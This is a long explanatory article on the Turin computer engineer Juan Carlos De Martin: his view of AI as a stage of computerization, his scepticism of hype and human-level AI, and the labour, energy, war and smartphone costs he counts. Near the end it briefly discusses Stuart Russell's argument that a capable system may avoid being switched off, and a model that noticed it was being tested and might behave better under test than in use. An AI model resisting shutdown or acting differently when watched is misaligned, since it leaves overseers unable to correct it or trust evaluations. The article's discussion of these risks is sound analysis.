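# Juan Carlos De Martin on artificial intelligence and the power of Big Tech

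## Who De Martin is and what he means by the computerization of the world

Juan Carlos De Martin is a computer engineer who teaches at the Politecnico di Torino, the technical university of Turin, Italy. Since 2010 he has written commentary in Italian national dailies about digital technology and its effects on society. He regards artificial intelligence (AI) as the newest stage in the spread of computers, which began in the 1940s. He doubts that it will lead to machines with human-level intelligence, and he worries mostly about who owns and controls it.

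Much of the debate he takes part in concerns generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content after training on very large amounts of data. It also concerns Big Tech, the few very large, mostly American companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, that run most of the digital services Europeans use. The European Union has three main laws in this area. The AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms' duties over content, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers the market power of the largest platforms. In a 2025 interview with TPI, *Le Big Tech minacciano la democrazia*, De Martin described the DSA and DMA as an attempt to contain Silicon Valley. He added that the United States attacked them as interference and that some Europeans fear the DSA will restrict free expression.

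### Career and public roles

De Martin took his degree and doctorate in Turin and spent the mid-1990s working on speech coding, which compresses a voice into few enough bits for a digital phone call. He did this work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and then, from 1996 to 1998, as an industrial researcher at Texas Instruments in Dallas. According to his April 2025 CV, he also filed patents and took part in international standards work there. Back in Italy, he led a multimedia research group at the National Research Council. In 2003 he and the jurist Marco Ricolfi started the Italian branch of Creative Commons, which writes licences that let authors permit the copying of their work. In November 2006 the two founded the Nexa Center for Internet & Society at the Politecnico. They modelled it on Harvard's Berkman Center, and De Martin still co-directs it.

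His technical work is on the periphery of AI. A speech recognition paper from his group won a conference prize in 2005. The Politecnico di Torino's catalogue of his recent publications includes co-authored studies of facial-analysis systems and Down syndrome, and of privacy risks in synthetic data. The university's *Internet Media Group* page also lists a 2025 workshop paper on gender stereotypes in language models, with Italian as the test case. In this work he measures how AI systems affect people, which makes him better qualified to discuss bias or the history of computing than what the next large models will be able to do.

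He has also organised a good deal of public debate. As the Politecnico's vice-rector for culture, he created a technology festival in 2019, co-curated with Luca De Biase, and the two then ran the 2020, 2022 and 2024 editions of its successor, Biennale Tecnologia. On Nexa's mailing list, De Martin once called technology "profoundly political" (translated from Italian) and pointed readers to a text he had written for the festival's opening. Biscuolo, a list member, replied by quoting the text's call to stop thinking of technology as a mere set of tools and see it as an inherent part of humanity, which shows that De Martin is not hostile to technology itself.

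De Martin has written columns for *La Stampa* (2010–2016 and 2020–2021), *La Repubblica* (2016–2019) and, since 2024, the left-wing daily *il manifesto*. In an early column on AI for *La Repubblica*, De Martin (2017) proposed setting the term aside for a moment because it muddles ideas and stirs strong emotions. He started instead with what computers had recently begun to do much better, such as transcribing speech or recognising a face or an early melanoma. He still talks about computers first. The titles of the five *il manifesto* columns that the Nexa Center lists for 2024 and 2025 mention smartphones, social media, computers and a "European surrender", but not AI.

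The Italian state has repeatedly asked for De Martin's advice on AI. He sat on the AI task force of AgID, the government's digital agency, in 2017 and 2018. From July to November 2021 he belonged to the working group on the national AI strategy, which three ministers had set up, and in 2021 and 2022 to a labour ministry group on algorithmic governance and the future of work. In 2022 and 2023 he was a member of the unit in the prime minister's office that evaluates the use of the state's "special powers", which allow Italy to block foreign takeovers of strategic firms or attach conditions to them. This last post is relevant to his later argument about Europe's dependence. When he complains that European leaders gave up control of their digital systems, he is criticising governments like the Italian ones he advised, so he has some knowledge of how such decisions are made and some responsibility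 for the governments' record.

Nexa also does AI research for TIM, Italy's former telephone monopoly. TIM gave 40,000 euros for *The Internet of Agents based on Large Language Models*, a project that De Martin and two others ran from September to December 2025. It also funds a second project, on the liability of those who develop, provide and use generative AI. De Martin sat on the scientific council of Vodafone Italia's foundation from 2013 to 2019. These ties are relevant because telecoms companies have a commercial stake in how AI agents use their networks and in who pays when AI does harm. But the 40,000 euros is a modest sum, and De Martin was already criticizing concentrated control before the 2025 contract.

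### From "digital revolution" to computerization

De Martin had already made that complaint in September 2021, in a page of free prose titled *Digital Machines Interest Me*. He wrote that digital machines are increasingly attached to human bodies and embedded in other things, which become "cyborg-things". Most people, he wrote, merely use machines "designed and controlled by a few", and those few also use, and often own, the data that everyone else produces. When he presented the text to the mailing list, he called it vaguely rhapsodic and full of simplifications, in a message that Lamanna (2021) quoted in reply.

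The more orderly version is *The computerization of the world and international cooperation*, a short essay in English that the Nexa Center (2024) published in December of that year. De Martin begins on 15 February 1946, when the United States publicly inaugurated ENIAC, which he calls the first electronic computer. (Britain's Colossus was secretly breaking codes two years earlier, but De Martin's argument doesn't depend on which came first.) People usually call the change that followed "the digital revolution". De Martin considers that "a fine expression" and has often used it, and Nexa lists an elective course for first-year students with that title. He now prefers "the computerization of the world" because he finds it "more explicative".

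He does not spell out the comparison, but his use of the phrase suggests why he likes it. "Revolution" implies a break, and "digital" leaves open what is spreading. "Computerization" names what is spreading, which makes it natural to ask where the computers have gone, who put them there and why.

De Martin divides the process into phases. From about 1946 to 1976, computers entered laboratories, large companies and state bodies. From about 1976 to 1996, cheap and powerful integrated circuits brought them into small businesses, homes, schools and civil society organisations. The third phase began in the mid-1990s, when the internet started to reach the general public, and in his view computerization only took off then. By 2024 most human beings owned a smartphone, and networked computers had been built into fridges, scales, lamps and watches, and installed in physical spaces as smart cameras,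 meters and home assistants. The fourth phase is AI, which De Martin attributes to ever more data, computing power and advanced techniques. He grants that it has produced "outstanding results in several fields".

The fourth phase fits the scheme less neatly than the others. De Martin defines the first three by where computers are and the fourth by what they can do, and an AI model in a data centre does not put a computer anywhere new. In the essay, ownership connects AI to the earlier phases, because AI needs huge investments and so strengthens the few companies that already run the data centres and submarine cables. De Martin assumes that AI is a stage in this older process and draws consequences from that, but he does not argue here against the view that AI is a new kind of thing.

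### How a computerized object changes

The most original part of the essay is a sentence about what happens to an object when someone puts a networked computer inside it. De Martin writes that the object's "ontological status", or the kind of thing it is, changes in three ways. It goes from passive to active, from "generally understandable to potentially opaque", and from "determined by local forces" to potentially operated by distant actors.

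The smart TV, first on De Martin's list of smart objects, is a good example, though he does not work through it himself. An old television turns a broadcast signal into picture and sound. It does nothing until its owner presses a button, a repairer with a circuit diagram can explain everything it does, and the broadcaster cannot tell what any particular set is showing. A smart TV has a processor, an operating system and an internet connection. It goes from passive to active because it can run programs while the screen is dark, record what its owner watches and send that record elsewhere. Its behaviour depends on software that the owner cannot normally read, so even a good repairer may be unable to say everything it does. The manufacturer can also change it remotely, with an update that rearranges the menu, adds advertising or withdraws an app.

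The old television set also depended on a distant broadcaster, without which it showed only static. But now a distant party can act on the set itself, and on one household's set at a time. De Martin's word "potentially" is important because a computerized object need not be opaque. Open software and a connection that the owner can switch off would remove much of the difference between the old set and a new one. This is presumably why he can object to how companies have computerized the world without objecting to computers.

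Objects that once worked on their own can now fail because a remote computer does, without anyone intending it. In October 2025 Daniela Tafani posted to the Nexa list a headline about a crash at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, that made 2,000-dollar smart beds overheat and get stuck upright. The headline is in the archive page headed Nexa Center's *Il potere del capitalismo digitale* (2025).

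AI agents, the subject of the TIM project, extend the same change. Nexa defines them as software that can act on third parties' services without a human in between, and says they are expected to bring a "paradigm shift" in how people use the internet. In De Martin's terms, the active thing in the house would be a program that books, buys and replies on its owner's behalf. Agents are the strongest argument for placing AI in his sequence, though a "paradigm shift" fits poorly with his thesis about continuity.

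### Three goals

De Martin objects that companies have so far computerized the world in a "strongly centralized fashion" and mostly for private profit. He acknowledges that this has brought many benefits for all. But he argues that companies neglected collective problems when they expected to make little money from solving them, and that many countries, including some in Europe, became "digital colonies" because they do not control the infrastructures that carry, store and process their information.

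He proposes three international goals for the next twenty years. First, each state should be able to develop its own digital capacity and autonomy. Second, the United Nations should set up procedures against the military use of AI, and the Geneva talks on AI-enabled warfare should end in a binding treaty, as earlier generations found international ways to contain chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Third, states should cooperate on shared problems such as climate, migration and trade, perhaps by giving UN-level institutions the means to pool data, skills and computing power. He closes with a 1956 speech in which Dag Hammarskjöld, then UN Secretary-General, said that the weakness of one is the weakness of all.

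De Martin's remedy does not quite match his diagnosis, because he blames companies but sets goals for states, and a state with full digital autonomy could still run a centralized and intrusive system at home. China is the obvious test. De Martin and Viola Negro have led a study of it, Nexa Center's *Chinese Civilization and the Computerization of the World*, planned for June 2025 to June 2026. They ask how a country that nobody mentioned in discussions of innovation in the 1990s became the main competitor of the United States in AI. China escaped the dependence that De Martin deplores in Europe, but meeting that first goal does not settle whether its citizens have more say over their machines.

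### Objections to the phrase and the picture

Bergantino (2025), Nexa's communication manager, announced the essay on the centre's mailing list on 8 January, in a thread titled *Nuovo articolo "The computerization of the world and international cooperation"*. Giacomo Tesio, a list member who shared most of the essay's premises, replied that the new phrase was much more descriptive than "digital revolution" but had three faults. First, it relies on an engineer's idea of a computer, while plenty of people with a smartphone in their hand will say they own no computer. Second, it makes people think of physical boxes, although most computers are software that imitates a machine; Tesio estimated that an ordinary Android phone runs about 300 of them as sold. Third, it is too broad, because nobody is computerizing the woods and wild animals of the Langhe, the Piedmont hills Tesio crosses every day.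 Tesio argued that those who do the computerizing apply it only to what they want to control, which is chiefly other people.

Tesio's own suggestion was "alienazione cibernetica" (cybernetic alienation), which would fit individuals, organisations and society as a whole. Tesio conceded that the term requires even more background knowledge than the word "computer", and put the question to De Martin by name. De Martin did not reply in the thread.

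The essay already answers part of the criticism. It explains "smart" as shorthand for computerized and connected, and it counts human beings among the things computerized, since they need a smartphone to work, study or travel. Tesio's point about control is harder to answer, because "computerization" does sound like something that just happens. But calling the process "alienation" would build a verdict into its name. De Martin wants to say that the same process could have gone differently and still could, so he needs a word that a defender of the present arrangement would also accept.

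A few days later another member, Marzocchi, raised a different omission in *computerizzazione, cooperazione internazionale, alfabetizzazione*. Marzocchi wrote that everyone is a digital colony, including the 340 million Americans outside the small circle of new conquistadors, and that autonomy for states will do little without digital education for their citizens. Alfredo Bregni replied that literacy was irrelevant and that engineers had designed computing too far from the people who use it. De Martin did not join this exchange either. Marzocchi's remark about Americans points to a real weakness in the vocabulary of colonies, which divides the world by country even though the divide De Martin describes also exists within the United States.

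De Martin returned to the subject in 2025 with "Sulla computerizzazione del mondo" ("On the computerization of the world"), an essay in issue 407 of the philosophy journal *aut aut*. According to the media sociologist Tiziano Bonini, who reviewed the issue in *Il potere del capitalismo digitale* (2025), the essay traces how computers went from conspicuous machines to invisible ones inside everyday objects, and treats the smartphone as an instrument of continuous surveillance. In this account, the data give Big Tech knowledge of society as a whole as well as of individuals, and the resulting concentration of power threatens democracy. The essay thus puts more weight on surveillance and democracy than the English essay, which focuses more on peace and the UN.

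Bonini accepts the description of power but thinks that De Martin and the other contributors make it look monolithic. For a book with Emiliano Treré, Bonini studied gig workers, online creators and activists and found that they work out together how the algorithms behave and then manipulate them. Uber drivers organise in "Surge Clubs", for example, and Instagram users form "pods". These findings count against any claim that platforms simply steer their users. They count less against De Martin's claim about objects, because a driver who outwits the pricing algorithm one evening is still using an app that Uber can rewrite overnight.

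## His case against AI hype and against expecting human-level machines

De Martin set out his view of AI hype most directly in an interview at Biennale Democrazia, a festival of public debate in Turin, in the spring of 2023. The surviving copy, Creatori di futuro's *Juan Carlos De Martin*, is an undated repost on an Italian website, but the interviewer quotes the film director Daniel Kwan's speech at the Oscars of 12 March 2023 and introduces De Martin as vice-rector, a post he left that June, according to his CV. The festival took place in late March, and the credits of its booklet include his name (Biennale Democrazia, 2023). He was therefore probably speaking about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He spoke in Italian, and the quotations below are translations.

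### Technology waves

The interviewer asked why new technologies keep being presented as indispensable, citing big data, blockchain, self-driving cars and ChatGPT. De Martin replied that he had seen a series of such announcements over 35 to 40 years. At first they reached only specialists, but from the 1990s they reached a growing public, which often greeted them like a gold rush.

De Martin described how a technology wave usually goes. A novelty "unfailingly" comes out of Silicon Valley, described in ambiguous, suggestive words that are typical of marketing and foreign to science. It saturates society until adopting it seems indispensable in every field. People listen to critics and work out what they themselves have been talking about only when the wave begins to fall. His examples were cloud computing, which he explained as "calculating on the clouds", and the fashion for big data. He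 said "artificial intelligence" was an expression from the 1950s that the industry had revived.

If he is right, schools, ministries and companies decide what to buy when they know least about it.

The consultancy Gartner has drawn a similar curve, the "hype cycle", since 1995, but it ends on a plateau where the technology has become ordinary and productive. De Martin's curve stops at the fall, which one of his own examples suggests is too early. People no longer get excited about cloud computing because most large organisations now rent it, and his later complaint about Europe's dependence on American companies would make little sense if the cloud had been a fad. The metaverse supports his case better. Facebook renamed itself after it in 2021, and by 2024 De Martin and two colleagues had published an article, listed by the Politecnico di Torino, titled "Il Metaverso non esiste (ancora)"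 ("The metaverse does not exist (yet)"). Both technologies had a wave of excitement but only the cloud came into lasting use, so such a wave is weak evidence about what will happen to AI.

Generative AI has also departed from the pattern in two ways. First, critics were heard early. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues published their paper on "stochastic parrots" in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT within days of the festival. Second, "unfailingly" no longer holds, because the Chinese company DeepSeek set off its own wave from Hangzhou in January 2025.

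### What had improved, and what to call it

De Martin accepted that the hype had some basis in real progress. He described AI as a field of computing research that began in 1956, went through periods of enthusiasm and disappointment, and then advanced sharply in some sectors in the ten years before the interview. He credited improved algorithms, some perhaps from the 1980s, but above all far more data and computing power. He said that gains in speech recognition, machine translation, chess and image recognition had produced "exorbitant expectations".

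Image recognition fits this explanation very well. In the 1980s, researchers worked out how to train layered neural networks by passing errors backwards through them. In 2012 a team in Toronto applied the method to more than a million labelled photographs, on two graphics cards, and easily beat its rivals at naming what was in a picture. Chess fits the explanation badly, because IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching huge numbers of moves, and DeepMind's AlphaZero learned in 2017 by playing itself, without any human games. The explanation also leaves out the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, which Google researchers published in 2017. De Martin said nothing in the interview about what ChatGPT could do.

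The interviewer, not De Martin, called language models "parrots" that randomly reassemble pieces of language. The interviewer added that AI cannot generalise, grasp cause and effect or use common sense, and asked why, if so, it is called intelligence.

De Martin addressed only the name "artificial intelligence". He would replace it at once with something "more neutral, dry" and less misleading about what AI can do. He said scientists coined it while seeking money from the Rockefeller Foundation. John McCarthy and three colleagues did use the phrase in a 1955 application to the foundation for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. But this is slightly at odds with his complaint about marketing words that are foreign to science, since scientists chose this one.

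De Martin did not suggest a replacement for the term. Stefano Quintarelli, an Italian internet entrepreneur who posts on the Nexa list, had proposed one in 2019: "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", or SALAMI, so that people would hear how odd it is to ask whether a SALAMI is conscious. De Martin has distanced himself from the usual term but still uses it. In the December 2024 essay for the Nexa Center, he wrote of the technologies "that today we call" AI. In May 2025 he circulated Boyle's *How humans can hold the line against AI hype* (2025), which opens with an instruction not to call ChatGPT a chatbot. His 2026 chapter in a book on AI and law is called "L'intelligenza artificiale: Il fatto" ("Artificial intelligence: The fact").

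### Why he said no to human-level AI

When the interviewer asked whether AI would ever reach a human level, De Martin said "No" and called this one of the expectations he found most unfounded. He accepted that people could in principle build a machine with something like human intelligence, on silicon or even on an organic base. But he argued that they must first understand how human intelligence works, and that even this would not be enough on its own. They are still far from that understanding, he said, because much of the brain's physiology is unknown and large questions such as consciousness remain open.

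Even if every step is correct, his argument shows only that we should not expect human-level machines yet. Neuroscience may advance, and he gave no reason to think the brain will always be poorly understood. The step about understanding, which he took from John Searle, has a more serious problem.

Searle, an American philosopher, made his case in 1980 with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out other shapes as the rules direct, and passes them back. The rules are so good that Chinese speakers think a native speaker wrote the replies. Yet the person understands none of it, and a computer following the same rules does nothing more. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to produce a mind.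 *L'uomo, da pensatore a classificatore* (Ingegneri, 2021), an Italian article on AI, opens with this conclusion. Searle also thought that brains produce minds through their physical powers, so anyone who wanted an artificial mind would have to duplicate those powers. This is presumably where De Martin gets the idea that understanding must come first.

But the Chinese room argument cannot show that machines will perform worse than people, because Searle supposes that the machine performs as well as a human being and argues that it still would not understand. *La inteligencia artificial como cuestión empírica* (Valor Yébenes, 2025) describes the 1950 paper that Searle was attacking, in which Alan Turing ended up affirming that computational procedures could take the place of human thought. Turing wanted to know what a machine could do in conversation, and whether machines will reach "a human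 level" is at least partly that kind of question. De Martin answered it with Searle's argument, which is about what goes on inside the machine.

De Martin needs a further premise to get from Searle's argument to a forecast about performance, namely that a machine can match what people do only by copying how they do it. His own examples count against this premise, since he said that speech recognition, translation and image recognition improved because of data and computing power. Nobody had to find out first how the brain does these things. Evolution is another counterexample, because it produced human intelligence without any understanding of how it works.

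A defender could make the weaker claim that shortcuts work for single tasks but not for general intelligence. On 30 September 2024 De Martin forwarded to the Nexa list, without comment, a news item about an argument of roughly this kind, *Don't believe the hype* (2024), from Radboud University in the Netherlands. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue that learning human-like cognition from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could ever supply them. If the proof applies to real systems, it supports De Martin's "no" far better than Searle does. However, a problem can be intractable in the worst case and still be manageable in the cases that occur, and human language and behaviour have a great deal of structure that a learner can exploit.

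The disagreement returned to the list in May 2026, when De Martin shared an open letter calling for "a realistic vision" of AI, again without saying whether he agreed with it. One of its promoters was the computer scientist Enrico Nardelli, whom De Martin called a friend. According to the letter, AI models are powerful at reorganising information already in their data but do not understand in the human sense. Giuseppe Attardi, a computer scientist from Pisa, refused to sign. He objected in *Re: Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* (Attardi, 2026) that nobody knows what "understanding in the human sense" is, so it makes little sense to deny it to a machine. He judges the systems by whether they can carry out the tasks people give them. Guido Vetere added that current systems no longer simply predict the next word, because developers surround the model with tools and repeated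 internal checks.

Attardi also wrote that many AI results could not have come from reorganising existing data. A member who signed as Giacomo asked for a couple of reproducible examples, "just so as not to limit ourselves to commercial anecdotes". One of the letter's backers conceded that a system might understand reality from text alone in mathematics, which needs no physical support, but said that in the rest of science claims must be tested against reality. Attardi said that a single counterexample would be enough.

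### The forecasts against late 2026

When Giacomo asked for a counterexample, a good one had existed for almost a year. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the next round starts from the best ones. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (grids of numbers) with complex entries in 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and for 56 years it was the best known method for matrices of this size that mathematicians could also reuse on larger ones. Anyone can check the new procedure by doing the algebra, and the models could not have copied it from their training data, because nobody had found it before.

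This counts against the idea that machines must copy human thinking before they can outdo experts on a hard problem. It does not refute Searle, who could have said that AlphaEvolve understands matrices no better than the person in the room understands Chinese. The concession about mathematics also still holds, because a mathematician can check a proof from the text alone, while most human work has to satisfy a client, a patient or a building inspector.

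For ordinary work, the Remote Labor Index is a better guide. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to test AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures how often evaluators judge the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That agent still failed on more than half the projects, and the index covers only work that can be done at a computer, so the result doesn't show that AI has reached a human level. But the score rose sixteenfold in thirteen months, which makes it hard to call the expectation of human-level machines unfounded.

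One problem is that "human level" has no single threshold. Pace, in *Artificial intelligence as human, experts*, reports that leading figures in the field believe AI has already equalled or passed people in several areas. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips. De Martin's "no" could still be right if the phrase means a mind like ours, but it already looks like a poor prediction of what machines will be able to do.

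His other forecast, about self-driving cars, was more specific, and it was wrong. He said that they had seemed imminent in 2018 and 2019, when Uber invested heavily in them, but had turned out harder than expected: "perhaps we will see them on the streets in decades, or perhaps never". He was right about the history, since Uber gave up and sold its self-driving unit in 2020. But that same year, more than two years before the interview, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. Its cars now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and people in Austin and Atlanta can book them through Uber. They stay within areas that the company has mapped, and no private car can yet drive itself everywhere.

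De Martin's claim about bubbles has held up better. In 2023 he described the situation as a mix of real advances, media bubbles and, "in certain cases", financial bubbles. *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble* (Zitron, 2025) goes much further, calling the AI trade "deeply unstable, built on vibes and blind faith". De Martin sent it to the Nexa list in July 2025 without comment. In the autumn of 2026 AI shares fell hard. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% in a day, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November.

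This is some evidence that investors had paid too much, though not all of it concerns AI's value. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and returns, but also about whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the building of data centres. The Nasdaq, at about 24,200 on 4 December, was still roughly double its level at the time of the interview. The internet kept growing after investors lost fortunes on internet companies in 2000, so even a crash would not show that the "no" to human-level AI was right.

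### Setting superintelligence aside

The interviewer asked about the singularity, the idea that machines will match and then surpass human intelligence. De Martin said he would not spend time on scenarios that some people find dystopian and others thrilling. "Let's concentrate on the problems we have in front of us, tangible, important," he said.

He has kept to this. When TPI asked him in December 2025 whether AI could make matters worse, he named its military uses and the greater surveillance it allows, and did not mention superintelligence. He did not repeat or retract his "no" to human-level AI then or in the 2024 essay, although in the essay he was more positive about AI's results than he had been in 2023.

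Part of his reasoning holds whether or not human-level AI is coming. Attention is limited, and a company that talks about machines taking over the world may get fewer questions about how it treats people now. But his advice also depends on his forecast. Worrying about superhuman AI is a waste of time if human-level AI will never arrive, but ignoring it is risky if human-level AI may arrive within a decade or two.

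Researchers who worry about losing control of AI think it could happen even if machines are not conscious and do not think as people do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued that people could lose control of a very capable system whose goal differs slightly from what they want, because almost any goal would give it a reason to avoid being switched off. Searle's argument does not answer this concern, since a machine that understands nothing could still outmanoeuvre its operators. Hinton left Google in May 2023, weeks after De Martin's interview, to speak freely about such dangers.

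Many on the Nexa list remain unpersuaded by Hinton. In a July 2026 thread on his claim that AIs are already like us, Frosio (2026), *They are already like us*, expressed some surprise at the generally negative reaction to a Nobel laureate who had spent a lifetime on neural networks. Lana (2026), replying to a message from De Martin that month, quoted a document Hinton had cited, in which an AI model writes to its testers, "I think you're testing me". Lana objected that Hinton had called the document a paper when it was product documentation. That is fair, but the observation matters wherever it was published. If a model can detect that people are testing it, it may behave better in the test than in use, which makes the test a poor guide to its safety. This is the kind of tangible problem De Martin asks people to concentrate on, and it gets worse as models become more capable.

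Safeguards take years to develop and treaties take longer, which is an argument for starting early. De Martin accepts this reasoning in the case of autonomous weapons. In 2024 he wanted a binding treaty on them when their widespread deployment was still mostly a risk.

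## The social costs he counts and the rules he asks for

Before listing AI's tangible problems, De Martin told Creatori di futuro in 2023 that he did not want to paint only a negative picture. If image recognition helps doctors read X-rays or find tumours earlier, he said, then "hurrah" (his words here and below are translated from Italian). He then asked what AI costs, including the costs hidden from its users. He named the people who label data and correct the systems' mistakes, the effects on work, and the consumption of energy and rare earths.

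The tumour example has held up well. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, which *The Lancet* published in full in January 2026, radiologists with AI support caught about 81% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 74% for radiologists without it. The radiologists with AI support raised no more false alarms and had far fewer scans to read.

But AI may do hidden harm even here. Researchers reported in 2025 that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland found precancerous growths in 28% of the colonoscopies they did without AI before their clinics introduced it, and in 22% afterwards. Something else may have changed in those clinics, but a skill that fades with disuse is the kind of social cost De Martin's question helps to identify.

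### Labour, energy and materials

De Martin's example of hidden labour was Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. When it answers correctly, he said, someone "perhaps in Madagascar or in Albania" has corrected its errors, in exhausting and alienating conditions. Bloomberg had reported in 2019 that thousands of people listened to Alexa recordings for Amazon, in places including Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania, and that some reviewed up to 1,000 clips in a shift. De Martin may have taken the Madagascar example from Antonio Casilli, a sociologist and Nexa research associate. Casilli and his colleagues have studied workers there who label data for French AI companies.

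Pay for this work now varies widely, and De Martin's description fits the bottom of the market but no longer all of it. In 2025 the Communications Workers of America, a union, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was 15 dollars an hour, and a quarter of them relied on public assistance. A union survey may attract people with grievances, but these workers live in a rich country, and companies can send the simplest tasks to much poorer ones. At the other end of the market, Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and grade training material, reported in October 2025 that it paid its contractors more than 85 dollars an hour on average.

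He did not say what effects on work he had in mind, and the evidence on jobs is mixed. Stanford economists found in 2025 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study the same year found that chatbots had almost no effect on anyone's pay or hours.

He gave no figures for energy either. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity the year before, 1.5% of the world's total, and expected the amount to more than double by 2030. In 2026 it put the growth during 2025 at 17%. AI accounts for only part of the total but is the main reason for the growth. A single question uses very little: Google measured the median text request to its Gemini assistant at 0.24 watt-hours, so about 400 of them use as much electricity as boiling a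 litre of water. (That leaves out training, and an agent that works for hours uses far more.)

Data centres also strain electricity supplies locally. In Ireland, they used 22% of metered electricity in 2024. One person asking a chatbot fewer questions will hardly change that, but a regulator can, by deciding where companies may build and with what power supply. This supports the view De Martin gave TPI in 2025, that individuals can do something but politics has to protect them "upstream" by setting rules.

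Rare earths are the weakest item on his list. Processors contain very little of them, and in a data centre they are mostly in the magnets of hard drives and cooling fans. Electric cars and wind turbines use much more. But De Martin added that he was talking about technology in general, not only AI.

### War and surveillance

Exhausting work and high electricity use are by-products that a company could reduce while selling the same service. Military use and surveillance, the two dangers De Martin named to TPI, come from the intended use of the technology, so a targeting system would still be dangerous even if it worked perfectly.

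He gave TPI no examples, but some were available. In 2024 *+972 Magazine*, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, keeping a human in charge of the decision offers little protection when the system produces names faster than people can check them.

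AI mainly makes surveillance cheaper. Governments could film crowds long before they could afford to identify every face in the footage. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned Pride events, which would have been far too laborious to do by eye.

### The same accounting for the smartphone

De Martin wrote a few sentences about AI's hidden costs but a whole book about the smartphone, *Contro lo smartphone* ("Against the smartphone") (De Martin, 2023). He first examines the device's parts, from the touch screen and battery to the operating system. He then follows it from the chemical elements through components, assembly and distribution to repair and disposal, before turning to its effects. When he announced the book on the Nexa list, he called it a sort of political economy of the smartphone as it really exists,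 with possible alternatives.

De Martin told the journalist Michele Gravino (2023), in *Un altro telefonino è possibile (forse)* ("Another phone is possible, perhaps"), that a phone contains at least 70 of the 83 non-radioactive elements. People have bought more than 15 billion smartphones since 2007, and they keep one for two years on average, according to the Jesuit journal La Civiltà Cattolica, which reviewed the book. Each replacement requires more mining, in some places amid armed conflict, and more factory work, often under inhumane conditions. It also creates more waste.

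Apple attributes roughly four fifths of an iPhone's emissions to its manufacture, so keeping a phone for twice as long avoids a lot of emissions. An AI data centre, however, uses most of its energy while running, and its owner may even save power by replacing old chips early. The book's remedies may therefore not suit AI, though its method still applies.

Smartphones took up about five hours of a user's day in 2022, or a third of waking life, according to La Civiltà Cattolica's summary. The other harms the journal lists include neck pain, a thumb that locks when bent, disturbed sleep, early eye disease, depression, low self-esteem and isolation. De Martin told Il Giorno, a Milan newspaper, in 2023 that depression had risen and school results had fallen since smartphones began to spread in 2012.

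The evidence for these claims varies. Sore necks are plausible, but the American Academy of Ophthalmology knows of no evidence that light from screens damages the eye. Many other things changed after 2012, so experiments are better evidence about depression than timing is. Before the 2020 US election, economists paid a large group of people to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Their mood improved by 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations, which is very little. The participants were adults, though, and De Martin is mainly concerned about adolescents.

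His reviewers did not discuss any of this. Casilli (2024), in *Against the Smartphone*, praised the book as realistic and minutely informed, and raised no real objection. He placed the mines for the battery's lithium in Congo, which in fact supplied most of the world's cobalt. He read the "against" in the title as the closeness of two people holding each other, which allows criticism but not rejection. De Martin told Gravino that he wanted to give readers a small shock, and that he objects to the form the smartphone has taken in fifteen years, not to the smartphone itself.

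### Twenty points for a different phone

The book ends with a twenty-point manifesto for a phone that its user controls as far as possible. When Gravino asked what another smartphone would look like, De Martin pointed to the Dutch Fairphone, which has replaceable parts, materials from countries without armed conflict and an open-source operating system. He also wanted an open market for apps, which EU law was about to require, and easier ways to switch off a phone's connections and microphone. La Civiltà Cattolica notes that some of the twenty points were already in force and that others would take longer.

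De Martin makes a broader demand just before the twenty points, which De Petra (2024), in *La macchina più utilizzata nella storia dell'umanità* ("The most used machine in human history"), considers even more important than the points themselves. De Martin wants people to be able to do whatever they need to without a smartphone "or any other device". He wants the law to recognise this as a right in all dealings with the state and for essential private activities. In his article for *La Repubblica* that September, he also argued on practical grounds that a society is fragile when one machine is the only way to do many things.

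This demand would apply to AI almost unchanged, letting a citizen refuse the chatbot and insist on a clerk. EU law offers only part of that. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, lets people contest many decisions that a machine makes alone and ask for a human to intervene, and the AI Act adds a right to an explanation in some cases. But neither law would help a patient who just wants to book a visit at a counter.

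The point about the microphone also applies to voice assistants, and user control would mean being able to choose or remove the AI model that comes with a phone. The point about repair applies less well. De Martin calls the smartphone the "neoliberal descendant" of the personal computer because its owner has limited control over it. A chatbot's user has even less, since the machine belongs to someone else and is in another country.

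De Petra likes the book but doubts that regulation is enough. He thinks even well-meant rules can create "the dangerous illusion" of governing companies much stronger than their regulators, unless a broad public understands what is at stake. As an example, he cites the book's account of how Apple and Google obstructed contact-tracing apps that could have saved many lives during the pandemic.

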